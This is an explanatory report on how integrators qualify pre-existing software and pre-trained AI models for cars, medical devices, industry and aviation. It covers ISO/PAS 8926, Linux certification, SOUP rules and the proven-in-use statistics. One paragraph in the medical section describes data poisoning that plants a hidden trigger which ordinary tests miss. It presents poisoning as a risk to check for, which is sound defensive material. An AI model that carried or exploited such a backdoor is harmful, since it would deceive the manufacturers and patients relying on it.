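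This approach gives an integrator the best evidence of the three, but only where a supplier set out to follow ISO 26262, so it doesn't help with large programs written for other purposes and under other rules. Red Hat, which sells Linux-based operating systems, complained that the standard dated from a time of small control units with predictable outputs and lacked support for complex existing systems. It joined the effort to add that support.

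### ISO/PAS 8926 and what it covers

The result was ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8926. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that a committee can publish more quickly than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8926 supplements the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and does not replace any part of it.

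A pre-existing software architectural element (PSAE) is already available software that was neither built to order for the current use nor developed to conform with ISO 26262:2018. It may be a commercial product or custom software, so a downloaded library and a carmaker's own routine from 2005 can both be PSAEs. A safety element out of context is not a PSAE if its developers followed the 2018 edition throughout.

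A software element is safety-related if the integrator assigns it safety requirements, or if its errors could cause the system to violate its own safety requirements. ISO gives the example of an operating system that hosts safety-related programs and keeps other programs from interfering with them.

The integrator must have four sets of documents about its own project before it starts: the software safety requirements for the new system, a safety analysis of the new software architecture, a description of the development environment, and the company's rules for functional safety. The supplier's requirements, designs, code and test reports are listed separately as information that the integrator "can" consider. A project can therefore begin without the supplier's cooperation, although missing records will affect how the integrator classifies the element.

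### Classification by process and complexity

The integrator rates the element on two scales. One, which the specification calls "provenance", covers uncertainty about the element's origins, but the rating depends mainly on the development process. The element is rated P1 if there is evidence of a process based on an appropriate standard, such as IEC 61508, DO-178C or the general software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207. It is rated P2 if the process has gaps that the integrator judges acceptable because they add little risk in this system or because the integrator can compensate for them. Any other element is rated P3.

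The other scale rates complexity, because faults are harder to find in a complicated program. The integrator chooses the measures and justifies the choice. These can include the number of lines of code, cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code) and qualitative judgements. The rating is C1 if no measure indicates high complexity, C2 if complexity is high but the resulting risk is either low enough in this system or manageable, and C3 otherwise.

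The two ratings together determine the class:

| Development process | C1: no sign of high complexity | C2: high, but acceptable or manageable | C3: high, without that justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: based on a recognised standard | Class I | Class II (Class I in some cases) | Class II |
| P2: gaps judged acceptable | Class I (Class II in some cases) | Class II | Class II |
| P3: anything else | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

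Clause 12 qualification is sufficient for Class I. For Class II, the integrator must plan additional safety activities suited to the element. The table's exceptions depend on how much work remains. An element rated P2 and C1 moves to Class II if closing the gaps in its process requires extra safety activities. One rated P1 and C2 may move to Class I if its developers' conformity with standards suggests that complexity adds little risk. An element that has to meet requirements at different ASILs can be in Class I only if the integrator treats all of it at the highest of those levels.

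In the table, complexity alone never rules out an element. A program rated C3 can still be used, with Class II activities, if its process is rated P1 or P2. The specification does suggest that a company may set its own complexity limit, above which an element would be too unmanageable to use. Even the worst combination is only "not recommended", so an integrator can still argue for using the element.

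Much therefore depends on the integrator, which decides whether a gap or a degree of complexity is acceptable and usually has a commercial reason to want the element. ISO requires a documented rationale for the ratings and suggests starting from a conservative judgement where the uncertainty is unclear. Independent reviewers can examine the ratings as part of the safety case, and the value of the classification depends largely on how willing they are to reject a weak rationale.

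### Impact analysis

Classification is part of a wider impact analysis, which examines the effects of using the element in the new system. Suppose an integrator wants to use an open-source networking library to receive messages from a radar unit that helps control the brakes. The integrator allocates safety requirements to the library, such as detecting a damaged message, and evaluates whether the library meets them at the highest ASIL involved. It also checks whether the existing documents provide enough evidence.

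The analysis covers the library's interfaces, hardware and timing. For example, two tasks might change the same message buffer at once and leave it with a mixture of old and new data. The integrator also checks configuration and calibration data, which may have suited an earlier product and need adapting. It then confirms that the computer has enough memory and processing time for the library and the other safety functions. A library that works on a desktop machine may fail in a car if a burst of messages delays the braking software.

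Unused functions get similar scrutiny. If the library contains a small web server, the integrator can exclude it from the build. If no setting allows this, the integrator must show that the server cannot interfere with the safety functions, for instance by tracing which parts of the program can call it or running simulations. The integrator must also show that the library has no unintended behaviour or that the remaining risk is sufficiently low.

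### Additional work for Class II

For a Class II element, the integrator evaluates suitability in more depth. If the design information is too limited to judge the element's effects on the new system, engineers analyse its architecture retrospectively and divide it into smaller parts. In the networking library, these might be the message buffers, the code that interprets messages and the timers. The engineers can then concentrate on the parts that the safety requirements depend on. The specification also allows decomposition within a Class II element, which means dividing a safety requirement between independent parts.

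The evaluation and verification have to meet the objectives in ISO. The integrator has to manage the failures that matter in the new system and apply suitable safety measures. For example, if the library might deliver an old radar message as new, a separate check on the message's age could catch the error. The integrator then provides evidence that the integrated library meets its allocated requirements and that the whole software design remains safe with it included.

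The assessment applies to one version and configuration of the element, so a carmaker that takes a new release or turns on another function cannot simply keep the old result. It has to keep the evidence up to date as part of the safety case.

### Linux in a vehicle computer

Linux, the free operating system that runs most internet servers, is a hard case for these rules. Carmakers are replacing many small control units with a few powerful computers, and Linux already supports the processors, networks and graphics that these computers use. The kernel, Linux's central program, controls access to memory and processing time, so if it fails, a safety program running on Linux may fail too.

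Linux's size and lack of a specification both make clause 12 difficult to apply. Codethink, a British software consultancy, puts the code base at nearly 30 million lines. Two of its engineers, Albertella and Sherwood (2021), explain in *Safety of Software-Intensive Systems from First Principles* that the kernel's developers do not formally document its requirements, architecture or design. The code and the developers' mailing lists are public and show how Linux evolved for a growing set of uses, but they do not specify what it must do in a particular car. Albertella and Sherwood estimate that perhaps more than 99 per cent of the code in a system of this size has nothing to do with safety functions.

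The open-source development model also causes problems. A carmaker and its supplier normally sign a development interface agreement, in which they settle who will carry out each safety activity and what evidence they will exchange. A paper in *Discussion papers related to the Linux Foundation ELISA project* contrasts this with the "pseudo" agreement possible for an open-source project. The kernel community has no customer in the ordinary sense. A carmaker can propose a change or pay engineers to take part, but it cannot order the community to write a design description. New kernel versions also appear every two or three months, regardless of the carmaker's schedule.

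Red Hat adds that certifying a complex automotive operating system can take three to five years under the traditional approach, and that a small change to its configuration can take most of another year. These figures come from a company with a product to sell, but they illustrate why a method designed for stable components is poorly suited to Linux.

### What ELISA and Red Hat have done

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, hosts the ELISA project to work on this problem. Its mission, according to ELISA Project's *ISO-PAS 8926 Overview and ISO 26262 3rd ed. Activity Planning* (2023), is to define shared elements, processes and tools that can help companies certify Linux-based systems. Its automotive working group used dashboard warning lights as a worked example to refine a qualification method. The example is modest, since the system only has to show the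 right symbol at the right time, but it gives the group a definite safety task for which to analyse Linux.

The ELISA Project's *A Maintainable and Scalable Kernel Qualification Approach for Automotive* (2021) describes an early proposal to combine clause 12 with Part 6 of ISO 26262, which contains the rules for developing new software. Daniel Bristot de Oliveira of Red Hat and Gabriele Paoloni, then at Intel, made the proposal and presented it at a workshop to get feedback. After ISO/PAS 8926 was approved, Paoloni, by then at Red Hat, and a colleague there gave ELISA's seminar on it.

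Red Hat has gone furthest in turning such work into certificates, which it obtained in stages from exida, a company that certifies safety products. exida's *Red Hat Achieves Major Milestone for In-Vehicle Linux w/ Functional Safety Certification* (2024) reported an ASIL B certificate for the Linux mathematics library alone. exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (2025) reported a certificate for "mixed criticality", the ability to run safety-related and other programs on the same computer. Later in 2025, exida stated in a Red Hat announcement that the first release of the In-Vehicle Operating System met exida's standard for ASIL B certification.

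That last certificate, for Red Hat's Linux product, is limited in scope. Red Hat describes the product as a safety element out of context that supports applications up to ASIL B on a predefined set of hardware. The approach covers selected programming interfaces, libraries, services and kernel subsystems, and the certificate includes the claim about mixed criticality. Carmakers also receive assumptions of use and safety guidance meant to help them achieve compliance for the complete system.

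A carmaker could therefore rely on the certificate for a dashboard program that runs on one of the listed chips, calls only the covered functions and meets the assumptions. If its engineers added their own driver to the kernel or moved the system to an unlisted chip, they would need further evidence. The certificate does not support a steering function at ASIL D or apply to the Linux kernel that anyone can download.

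Red Hat's description combines safety elements out of context with pre-existing software, which the standards treat separately. The product is a safety element out of context because Red Hat had to assume how carmakers would use it. Much of the code existed before the safety work began. Red Hat assessed that code using Part 6 as a framework and aligned its approach with ISO/PAS 8926.

The specification's table helps explain why this is plausible. The kernel community reviews changes and keeps a detailed history, but it follows no recognised process standard, so P1 would be hard to claim. The kernel is also complex by almost any measure. If an integrator can justify either P2 or C2 for the parts it needs, Linux falls into Class II. If it can justify neither, the rating is P3 and C3, and the specification does not recommend using Linux. Both are easier to justify for a limited set of functions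 on known hardware.

### Objections to certifying Linux this way

Before the specification and the certificates appeared, Albertella and Sherwood called the out-of-context approach "fundamentally inapplicable" to systems with complex software. They argued that safety is a property of a whole system, because a component that is safe in one car may be dangerous in another, and an unforeseen interaction can cause an accident even when no component fails. They accepted that analysing hazards for an imagined system can be useful, but feared that customers who were told this was sufficient would be tempted to skip analysing the real one.

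They would instead begin with a particular system and define what it needs from Linux. Engineers would look for how interactions between Linux and other components could cause harm, then derive constraints and tests from what they find. Because Linux has no specification to test against, they suggest running the same tests on many past versions, perhaps the last thousand, to see whether the required behaviour has stayed stable. They would also break the software deliberately to check that the tests and safeguards detect the faults. Codethink has used parts of this approach with its clients, so it too has a commercial interest in the argument.

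exida's reply to opponents of open source in safety-related systems was sharper. In a statement published by Red Hat, it attributed continuing opposition to "a few vested interests" who had not learned how the community works. That may answer a general prejudice against open source, but it does not address an objection to judging complex software outside its system.

The assumptions of use partly answer the objection, because they make the certificate conditional and leave the carmaker responsible for checking the conditions. But carmakers may not check them. ZVEI, which supports the use of these elements, warns that customers can easily overlook the work involved. The critics argue persuasively that the analysis must be repeated for each car, but their case for dismissing the approach altogether is less convincing, because evidence about a fixed set of functions on fixed hardware can still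 save work if the assumptions hold.

### The next edition of ISO 26262

ISO is revising all of ISO 26262. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) lists a twelve-week ballot on the draft starting on 14 October 2026, which would end in early January 2027. The draft's scope still includes the qualification of software components and the proven-in-use argument. The safety company UL Solutions predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new version would be published in 2027, which remains possible if the ballot goes smoothly. Until then, integrators work with the 2018 edition and ISO/PAS 8926.

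### A small program with millions of weights

The classification rules in ISO/PAS 8926 do not mention neural networks, so we can only infer how they would apply to one. A pedestrian detector, for example, might have 20 million weights and a few hundred lines of code that repeatedly multiply and add. The program is short, and its cyclomatic complexity is low because it does nearly the same arithmetic for every image. An integrator who considered only program length and cyclomatic complexity would rate it C1.

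That rating would be hard to defend. ISO defines complexity by how hard an element's design, implementation or functions are to understand and verify, and the integrator has to justify the measures it uses. The weights determine most of the detector's behaviour, and neither measure counts them. Treating the weights as calibration data would not avoid the problem. An engineer can check whether a stored wheel diameter is sensible, but no single weight has a meaning to check. C2 would be fair if the rest of the system keeps the risk low or manageable, for instance because the detector only adds a warning to a separate braking function. The rating would probably be C3 if the detector alone decided when to brake.

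The mistake would matter because C1 combined with P1 or P2 normally leads to Class I and clause 12. The structural coverage that clause 12 requires at ASIL D would then be almost worthless, because a single photograph of an empty road could exercise nearly every line of the program without showing how it responds to a pedestrian.

The process rating is also hard to assign. A general software standard covers the few hundred lines of code well but gives little guidance on collecting and labelling images, which largely determine what the detector does. A carmaker that trained the model itself could document its methods, perhaps using ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, and argue for P2 or better. If it downloaded the model without training records, it would usually have to accept P3. A downloaded detector that decides alone when to brake would then fall into the one combination that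 the specification defining these ratings does not recommend.

With effective safeguards around it, the same downloaded model might be rated C2 and fall into Class II. The integrator could then name the network's layers as its smaller parts, but could not readily allocate a requirement such as "recognise a child beside a parked car" to any one of them. Most of the safety measures would have to be outside the model.

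## Whether a pre-trained model can be handled as software of unknown provenance

Medical device rules offer the simplest way to accept a model that comes without training records. IEC 62304 lets a manufacturer use software of unknown provenance (SOUP) without finding out how its supplier developed it, provided the manufacturer controls the risks of using it in the device. If a downloaded model counts as SOUP, the manufacturer already has a procedure for it, and a carmaker could borrow the approach. Two groups of researchers have examined this idea, and both conclude that the SOUP rules apply to pre-trained models but would add to them.

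### The case for treating a model as SOUP

ResNet50 is an image-recognition network whose weights anyone can download. It fits the IEC 62304 definition of SOUP as well as a free communications library does, because it is generally available and its developers did not make it for a medical device. A manufacturer can package such a model with the application as a library, load it as data at runtime, or access it through another company's service. Stirbu and colleagues argue that the model is SOUP in all three cases.

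A team could easily leave a model out of its register of components if the program loads the model as data, because a file of weights looks like a configuration file. Someone could then change the device's behavior by replacing the file, without changing any code.

Stirbu and colleagues say the manufacturer should list the model as an item in the software design, plan its integration, manage its risks and check it for security threats. The manufacturer should also obtain documentation from the model's developer on at least the input data, the algorithm's design and the output decisions. These three topics match a classification of risks by the consultancy Deloitte. Training data may be biased or unlike the data the device will receive. The algorithm may contain technical errors, or an attacker may manipulate its inputs. Users may also misinterpret the output, as when a doctor reads a score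 of 0.8 as an 80 per cent chance of cancer although the developers never intended it as a probability.

The developer can also supply a validation data set of inputs and expected results. The manufacturer runs the inputs through the finished device and compares the results. If they differ, the manufacturer's engineers may have resized the images wrongly or swapped two colour channels. A match shows that the engineers installed the model correctly, but not that the model suits the device's patients.

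Stirbu and colleagues recognised in 2021 that models also create records that medical regulation did not yet cover. The training data and the experiments behind a model need version control, as code does. Once the device is in use, the manufacturer has to watch for drift, a gradual change that makes the model less accurate. The manufacturer may also need access to the training data to check that its monitoring suits the model. If a model keeps learning in service, its version number no longer identifies its behaviour.

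Their classification is convincing, because the definition depends on who made the software and for what purpose, and does not exclude software that consists mostly of weights. But they argue from the wording of the standard and do not work through an example device, so they establish that the rules apply without testing whether the rules are adequate. Their proposal also depends on documents that IEC 62304 does not require anyone to supply, such as a description of the training data.

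### The case that the SOUP rules are not enough

In *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*, St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues accept that pre-trained models are software of unknown provenance (SOUP) but call them "a special kind of SOUP". They object that current standards require no more control over a model than over any other third-party item, such as a programming interface, although models bring risks that the healthcare industry does not yet understand well. They found no project at the international or European standards bodies to write rules for pre-trained models in healthcare.

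Some of these risks come from the breadth of the original training. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, learned from a huge body of general text, including Wikipedia. St John Lynch and colleagues point out that such text could contain false medical claims, for example that an alkaline diet cures cancer. A developer can adapt BERT to a new task by adding a single output layer and training the model on relatively little data, but it is hard to know how much the earlier text still affects the answers.

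Repeated reuse makes such effects harder to trace. TELL 2.0, a tool that uses reading, writing and recall tasks to help diagnose cognitive problems, relies on RoBERTa, a model derived from BERT. TELL's developers trained it in Spanish, and its technology is also meant to support MemoryTell, an English-language tool for memory problems. St John Lynch and colleagues warn that slang, accents and differences between languages could produce wrong results for some groups of patients, but do not report that this has happened.

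They also describe Swedish researchers who downloaded SweDeClin-BERT, a model already trained on clinical language, to find harmful drug reactions in patient records. The researchers had to label more examples and train the model further before it reached an F1 score of about 0.8. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases the model finds, and 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence against the SOUP rules than it looks, because a manufacturer that specified the performance it needed and tested the model, as IEC 62304 already requires, would have found the shortfall.

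Data poisoning is a better example. An attacker adds a small amount of manipulated data to the training set, and the model behaves normally except when its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests will almost certainly not include the trigger, and it will not appear in any published list of faults. Because nobody can inspect a very large data set by hand, the manufacturer depends on the integrity of people it may not be able to identify. St John Lynch and colleagues want a specific requirement to check for poisoning.

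Suppliers have reasons to avoid responsibility for medical uses of their models. Microsoft states that its healthcare models are for research and development and not for clinical use as they stand. The Consumer Technology Association, an American trade body, has urged the FDA to clarify that its quality system rules do not apply to developers of third-party foundation models. If the FDA agreed, the device maker would remain responsible for a model that its developer had never prepared for medical use. St John Lynch and colleagues accept this allocation of responsibility. For a model whose source data are unavailable, they recommend "worst-case" verification but do not define the term.

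In October 2025, 44 people at a medical device cybersecurity conference in Boston were given a short quiz to find out how manufacturers regard pre-trained models. Thirty per cent said they used such models in developing their products, 61 per cent said they did not and 9 per cent were unsure. Asked what a pre-trained model was, 34 per cent chose a SOUP item under IEC 62304, 43 per cent an AI component, 14 per cent an integrated software item and 6 per cent "other".

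St John Lynch and colleagues interpret the spread of answers as a lack of understanding. But a model can be both an AI component and SOUP, so someone who chose "AI component" may have understood the rules. The four reported figures add up to only 97 per cent, and the results do not show whether the people who used such models were the ones who classed them as SOUP. The researchers describe the quiz as only an early indicator. Still, it suggests that a manufacturer can't assume its staff will put a downloaded model through the SOUP procedure without being told to.

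### A checklist for pre-trained models

St John Lynch and colleagues propose a long checklist for manufacturers and regulators. Its main subjects are:

- the model's exact version and architecture, and how it differs from any published design on which its developers based it;
- the type, amount, source and quality of the training data, how people labelled the data, and how the developers divided them between training and testing;
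- the original task, the training settings and the results on that task;
- how closely the original task resembles the new one, how much further training the model needs, and what bias may carry over;
- whether the model gives the same output for the same input, and how well it copes with noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated inputs;
- what prevents someone from extracting personal data from the model.

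The loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise, is one of several items that show why a general software review would be insufficient. If a model has to outline small tumours that cover 1 per cent of a scan, it can mark every point as healthy and still be right about 99 per cent of them. A formula that rewards overall accuracy could therefore produce a useless device. The manufacturer needs to know which formula the original developer used and whether it suits the medical task.

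The checklist also covers testing. Evaluators repeat the training with the provider's examples and settings and record how the error falls. They use test data that the developers did not use in training, combine cases from different patient groups, and feed in images of the wrong kind to see whether the model still answers confidently. On atypical or difficult cases, the model should still reach its provider's claimed baseline performance. This criterion is surprisingly strict, because the baseline is usually an average over easy and difficult cases, so many useful models would probably fail.

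Most items, however, depend on how much documentation the supplier has provided, and the checklist gives no rule for rejecting a model that has none. The checklist would therefore help most with a cooperative supplier. St John Lynch and colleagues suggest publishing it as an international technical report, which would be guidance rather than a requirement. Two of them sit on standards committees that could take up such work.

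### SOUP and pre-trained models compared

The table compares a conventional component with a pre-trained model on five points that matter in accepting SOUP.

| Point | Conventional SOUP | Pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The integrator can require a correct result from each function | The integrator can limit error rates over a defined range of inputs |
| Source code | If available, it shows the rule behind each result | The code shows the arithmetic; the weights do not show the rule |
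| Design records | Engineers can partly reconstruct them from the program | Choices about data and labels leave no readable trace in the weights |
| Known defects | Usually separate faults, with causes and remedies | Usually average error rates and general limitations |
| Unused functions | The integrator can remove or disable them, or show that nothing calls them | They share weights with the functions the system needs |

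Take a device that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung so that a radiologist sees them first. The manufacturer could require the model to flag at least 95 per cent of collapsed lungs in adults, on images from four named scanners. Tests can show whether the model meets this requirement. But it could meet the requirement and still miss five in every hundred collapsed lungs, with no restriction on which ones. If most of the misses were in patients with pacemakers, the model would be dangerous for those patients. The manufacturer could set a separate target for each group of patients, but only for groups that somebody has thought of.

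Public weights are closer to a compiled program than to open source code. Developers change a model by altering its training data or training program, much as they change a conventional program by editing its source code. An integrator that received the training data and training program could look for kinds of patient missing from the data and correct wrong labels.

Missing design records are harder to replace for a pre-trained model than for conventional software. An engineer can recover a library's structure and much of its logic by reverse engineering it, but nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights that its developers discarded all the blurred training images, or that two doctors disagreed about a tenth of the labels.

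Lists of known defects also lose most of their value with a pre-trained model. A software library's list might include a counter that overflows after 49 days of continuous running, and the manufacturer could respond by restarting the device every month. A model's developer normally expects some wrong answers and does not record each one as a bug. St John Lynch and colleagues mention a public leaderboard that ranks medical language models by accuracy, but consider it a rough guide at best, because scores depend on the test data and settings, and developers can inflate them by testing repeatedly on the same data.

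The fifth difference, which affects almost every reused model, is that engineers cannot remove the abilities they don't need. ResNet was originally trained on 1,000 categories of everyday object. Engineers who adapt it for X-rays replace the final layers, which produce those categories, but keep earlier layers that detect edges and shapes for both tasks. Because the tasks share these layers, engineers cannot cut out the part that distinguishes breeds of dog. They can restrict which of a language model's outputs the rest of the system accepts, but the unwanted abilities remain in the model.

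The SOUP rules therefore give the manufacturer a sound way to identify the model, record its version, define its role and consider what happens if it is wrong, but they help much less in predicting when it will be wrong. SOUP treatment may be nearly sufficient if a conventional safeguard makes every credible error harmless. But when a wrong answer can hurt someone directly, the manufacturer needs evidence about training and performance that IEC 62304 does not require for SOUP.

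### Open weights, hosted models and further training

The evidence an integrator can gather also depends on how it obtains the model. With open weights, the integrator has a fixed file. It can record the file's checksum, keep a copy in case the publisher withdraws it, and run as many tests as it can on the hardware the product will use. It usually lacks the training data, the labelling instructions and the reasons for rejecting earlier versions. As with the Linux kernel, there may be no supplier with a duty to answer questions. The integrator may also be unable to tell whether its test images were in the training data, a real possibility if both came from public collections. A model can do well on images it was trained on and badly on new ones, so the integrator needs test images that it collected itself.

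A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and the integrator sees only the answers. The supplier may replace the weights, change the instructions that accompany each request or add a filter, and earlier test results may no longer apply. IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to specify the hardware and software that SOUP needs, but here the supplier chooses both. A device that checks its software at start-up, as the FDA recommends, could confirm only the version label that the service reports. The network adds delays and outages. A contract can fix a version for a period and require notice of changes, which makes a hosted model easier to assess. However, the integrator cannot independently check that the supplier complies.

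An integrator that trains a model further becomes one of its developers. It knows its own data, settings and test results, and it can apply a full development process to this last stage, but the base model is still SOUP. An engineer who changes 40 lines of a conventional library can list them and examine what they affect. Further training may alter every weight slightly, so no such list exists. If the integrator trains only the final layers, the other layers stay unchanged, and the division between old and new is clearer.

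St John Lynch and colleagues note that a model can also lose earlier abilities as it learns a new task (catastrophic forgetting). If a carmaker trains a pedestrian detector further on night-time images, the detector may get worse in daylight, so the publisher's test results no longer describe the model in the car. The carmaker has to test the model again across its whole intended use, and should not classify it as entirely its own work just because its engineers ran the last stage of training.

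### China's standard for pre-trained models

China has a standard for pre-trained models in AI medical devices, the State Drug Administration's *Artificial intelligence medical device* (YY/T 1833.5, 2024), which took effect on 15 October 2025. It applies to any such model, whether it comes from the manufacturer, another supplier or an online platform. It is a recommended industry standard, so it does not bind manufacturers as a regulation would.

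The standard has three main parts, which set requirements for describing the model, define its quality characteristics and give methods for evaluating them. *Interpretation of the Sectoral Standard Artificial Intelligence Medical Device* (Luo, Mao and Meng, 2025) analyses these parts to help manufacturers assess models carefully when selecting them and use fewer poor or high-risk ones. Mao and Meng helped draft the standard. St John Lynch and colleagues checked their own checklist against the standard and adopted some of its guidance, without marking which passages came from it. Their checklist therefore gives a fair idea of the subjects an evaluation covers.

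The State Drug Administration left the evaluation of the model's development process out of the standard. It reasoned that a pre-trained model is not itself a medical device, that the technology is changing quickly and that rules about development could limit innovation. It also acknowledged that, for technical, commercial and policy reasons, manufacturers do not fully understand how others developed and controlled these models. This reasoning resembles that behind the SOUP rules.

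An evaluation applies to a specific version at a specific time. This also holds for models that keep learning and for hosted services that their suppliers update, and later changes fall under China's rules on changes to medical devices. This principle is sensible, but it works only if the manufacturer learns of the change. The standard also cannot make a foreign publisher of a free model write the description. Its main benefit is that it gives manufacturers a recognised basis for preferring a well-documented model and clearly shows suppliers that want to sell to medical companies what to write.

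### ISO/PAS 8800

For road vehicles, the main AI document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian against a low sun. It covers AI in the vehicle generally, including uses outside ISO 21448; ISO's example is an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

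In the August 2024 draft, ISO explained that AI applications vary too much, and change too quickly, for it to prescribe in detail the processes or product properties that make the remaining risk acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for each project, which is a safety case for the vehicle's AI parts that can combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning. A carmaker with a downloaded detector can at least build this argument from its own tests and from safeguards elsewhere in the car, but an assessor gets less help in deciding how much evidence is enough.

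A pre-trained model fits the clause on data worst. The clause describes a life cycle in which engineers analyse how a data set could compromise safety, write requirements for it, design it, collect it, verify and validate it, and maintain it. A carmaker that trains its own detector might conclude from the analysis that children beside parked cars are a critical case, and require several thousand images of them in different weather conditions. For a downloaded detector, someone else has already made those decisions, perhaps without cars in mind. The carmaker can apply the life cycle to its test images and to any further training, but not to the data that shaped most of the weights. An honest carmaker would state this gap in its assurance argument and explain what compensates for it.

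The ISO/PAS 8800 clause on confidence in development frameworks and other tools raises a similar difficulty. A framework is the software that engineers use to build and train a neural network, and a fault in it could produce a faulty model even if the data were correct. A carmaker can examine the framework on its own computers, but the publisher may have trained the model three years earlier with a different version on different hardware. The carmaker can't examine that earlier setup unless the publisher kept a record of it.

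An annex in the draft analyses where ISO 26262 does not fit machine learning and suggests how to adapt it. The annex has sections on Parts 4 and 6 of ISO 26262, which cover system and software development, but none on Part 8, which contains the rules for qualifying existing components. Transfer learning, the reuse of a model trained for another task, appears in a different annex under measures for safer training. ISO thus treats it as a development technique, and no heading in the draft is about accepting a model from an outside supplier.

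The two automotive specifications therefore leave a gap. ISO/PAS 8926 explains how to classify existing software but does not mention neural networks, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers neural networks but organises much of the work around training that the carmaker or its supplier can direct. An integrator with a downloaded model has to combine them without much guidance. BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 for a traffic-sign detector, which follows the safety requirements through the AI life cycle into an assurance argument. The example could help an integrator structure the argument, but an integrator that took no part in training would have to find substitutes for some of the evidence.

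Hosted models are mostly outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. It excludes the development of AI that is not part of the vehicle, but includes the vehicle's interactions with that AI. A carmaker that uses a remote model to identify obstacles must therefore consider the effects of a late or wrong response. For the model's training, the remote company should follow guidance from its own field or, where none exists, use ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference.

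ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. It first planned to split the document into parts of the same provisional type, but abandoned that plan on 16 March 2026, according to ISO's record for Part 2. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* shows a new project, registered on 7 October 2026, for a full International Standard. It will contain general requirements for any kind of AI, and later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. ISO registered Part 1, on definitions and concepts, the same day. Any rules on pre-trained models would probably be among the detailed rules for machine learning, so they may come last. Work on a report of examples began in June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, an entry from DIN, the German standards body.

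### ISO/IEC TS 22440

Industrial integrators will have a more general document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, states that engineers should use it together with the functional safety standards for their industry. In a factory, that would usually mean IEC 61508 or a standard based on it.

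The specification distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to keep an AI system safe, and using AI to design and check safety functions. This distinction is helpful for pre-trained models. If a downloaded model steers a warehouse robot and a conventional laser scanner stops the robot whenever someone comes near, the integrator can assign the main safety requirement to the scanner. If the model itself has to recognise the person, the missing training records matter far more. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2, the guidance has the same scope, and the work also covers how security threats can affect safety.

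An earlier report on the same subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives some idea of what is expected of training. Its contents, as listed by Standards Australia, include an analysis of which software techniques in IEC 61508 apply to AI and a failure analysis of training, in which engineers examine each step for ways it could go wrong. They might ask, for example, how a wrong label could pass review, or how the same image could end up in both the training and the test data. An integrator can do this for training that it carried out or observed. For a downloaded model, it could list the possible failures but could not check whether anyone had prevented them.

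ISO/IEC has not finished the series. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's catalogue entry for that part, *Artificial intelligence*.

### Aviation's draft standard

SAE International and its European partner EUROCAE are preparing a stricter and narrower aviation document, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It would cover both aircraft and air traffic systems. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming to publish it at the end of that year, but by August the two organisations had set a target of June 2026 and were dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

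SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators, describes the draft as it stood in August 2025. Engineers treat the model and the data processing it needs as a single bounded unit, called a machine learning constituent. The wider system's requirements set the unit's performance, data quality and development process. Once in service, the model counts as software and is either correct and qualified or neither. An applicant therefore could not excuse a poor model by pointing out that all models make mistakes. The requirements have to state the acceptable error rate from the start.

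The process centres on "learning assurance", which means controlling how the model learns to limit development errors. A downloaded model lacks evidence of that control, so an applicant would probably have to obtain the original developer's records or train a replacement. The first issue also covers only models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and do not change in service. Many large pre-trained models learn first from unlabelled data, so it is doubtful whether they would qualify even if their developers disclosed everything.

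For aircraft, the first issue applies only up to Level C, the third most demanding of DO-178C's five levels. The committees chose this limit to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, and they intend a second issue to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. An applicant will not be able to rely on the first issue for any learned component at Level A or B, even one it trained itself with complete records.

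## What a record of past use can prove

An integrator can use a component's service record as evidence without knowing how the component was designed, coded or trained. If a library has run in a million cars for five years and nobody has seen it fail, that should be some evidence that it is reliable. The proven-in-use routes in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 rest on this idea. The strength of the evidence can be calculated statistically, and the same calculation applies to a communications library and a neural network, provided that its assumptions hold for both.

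### Counting hours without a failure

Suppose that a component fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The longer a clean record lasts, the harder it is to believe in a high λ, because a component that bad would probably have failed by now. The integrator chooses a confidence level C, say 99 per cent, and looks for the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 1 per cent chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C and solving for λ gives:

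λ = −ln(1 − C) / t

At confidence C, the record supports the claim that the true failure rate is no higher than this value. For 99 per cent confidence the numerator is about 4.6, so showing a rate no higher than 10⁻⁸ per hour requires about 4.6 × 10⁸ failure-free hours. One machine running continuously would take about 53,000 years, but a million cars each driven for 400 hours a year would take about 14 months. The table applies the formula to other rates and confidence levels.

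| Rate to support, per hour | 70% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 12 million hours | 30 million hours | 46 million hours |
| 10⁻⁸ | 120 million hours | 300 million hours | 460 million hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

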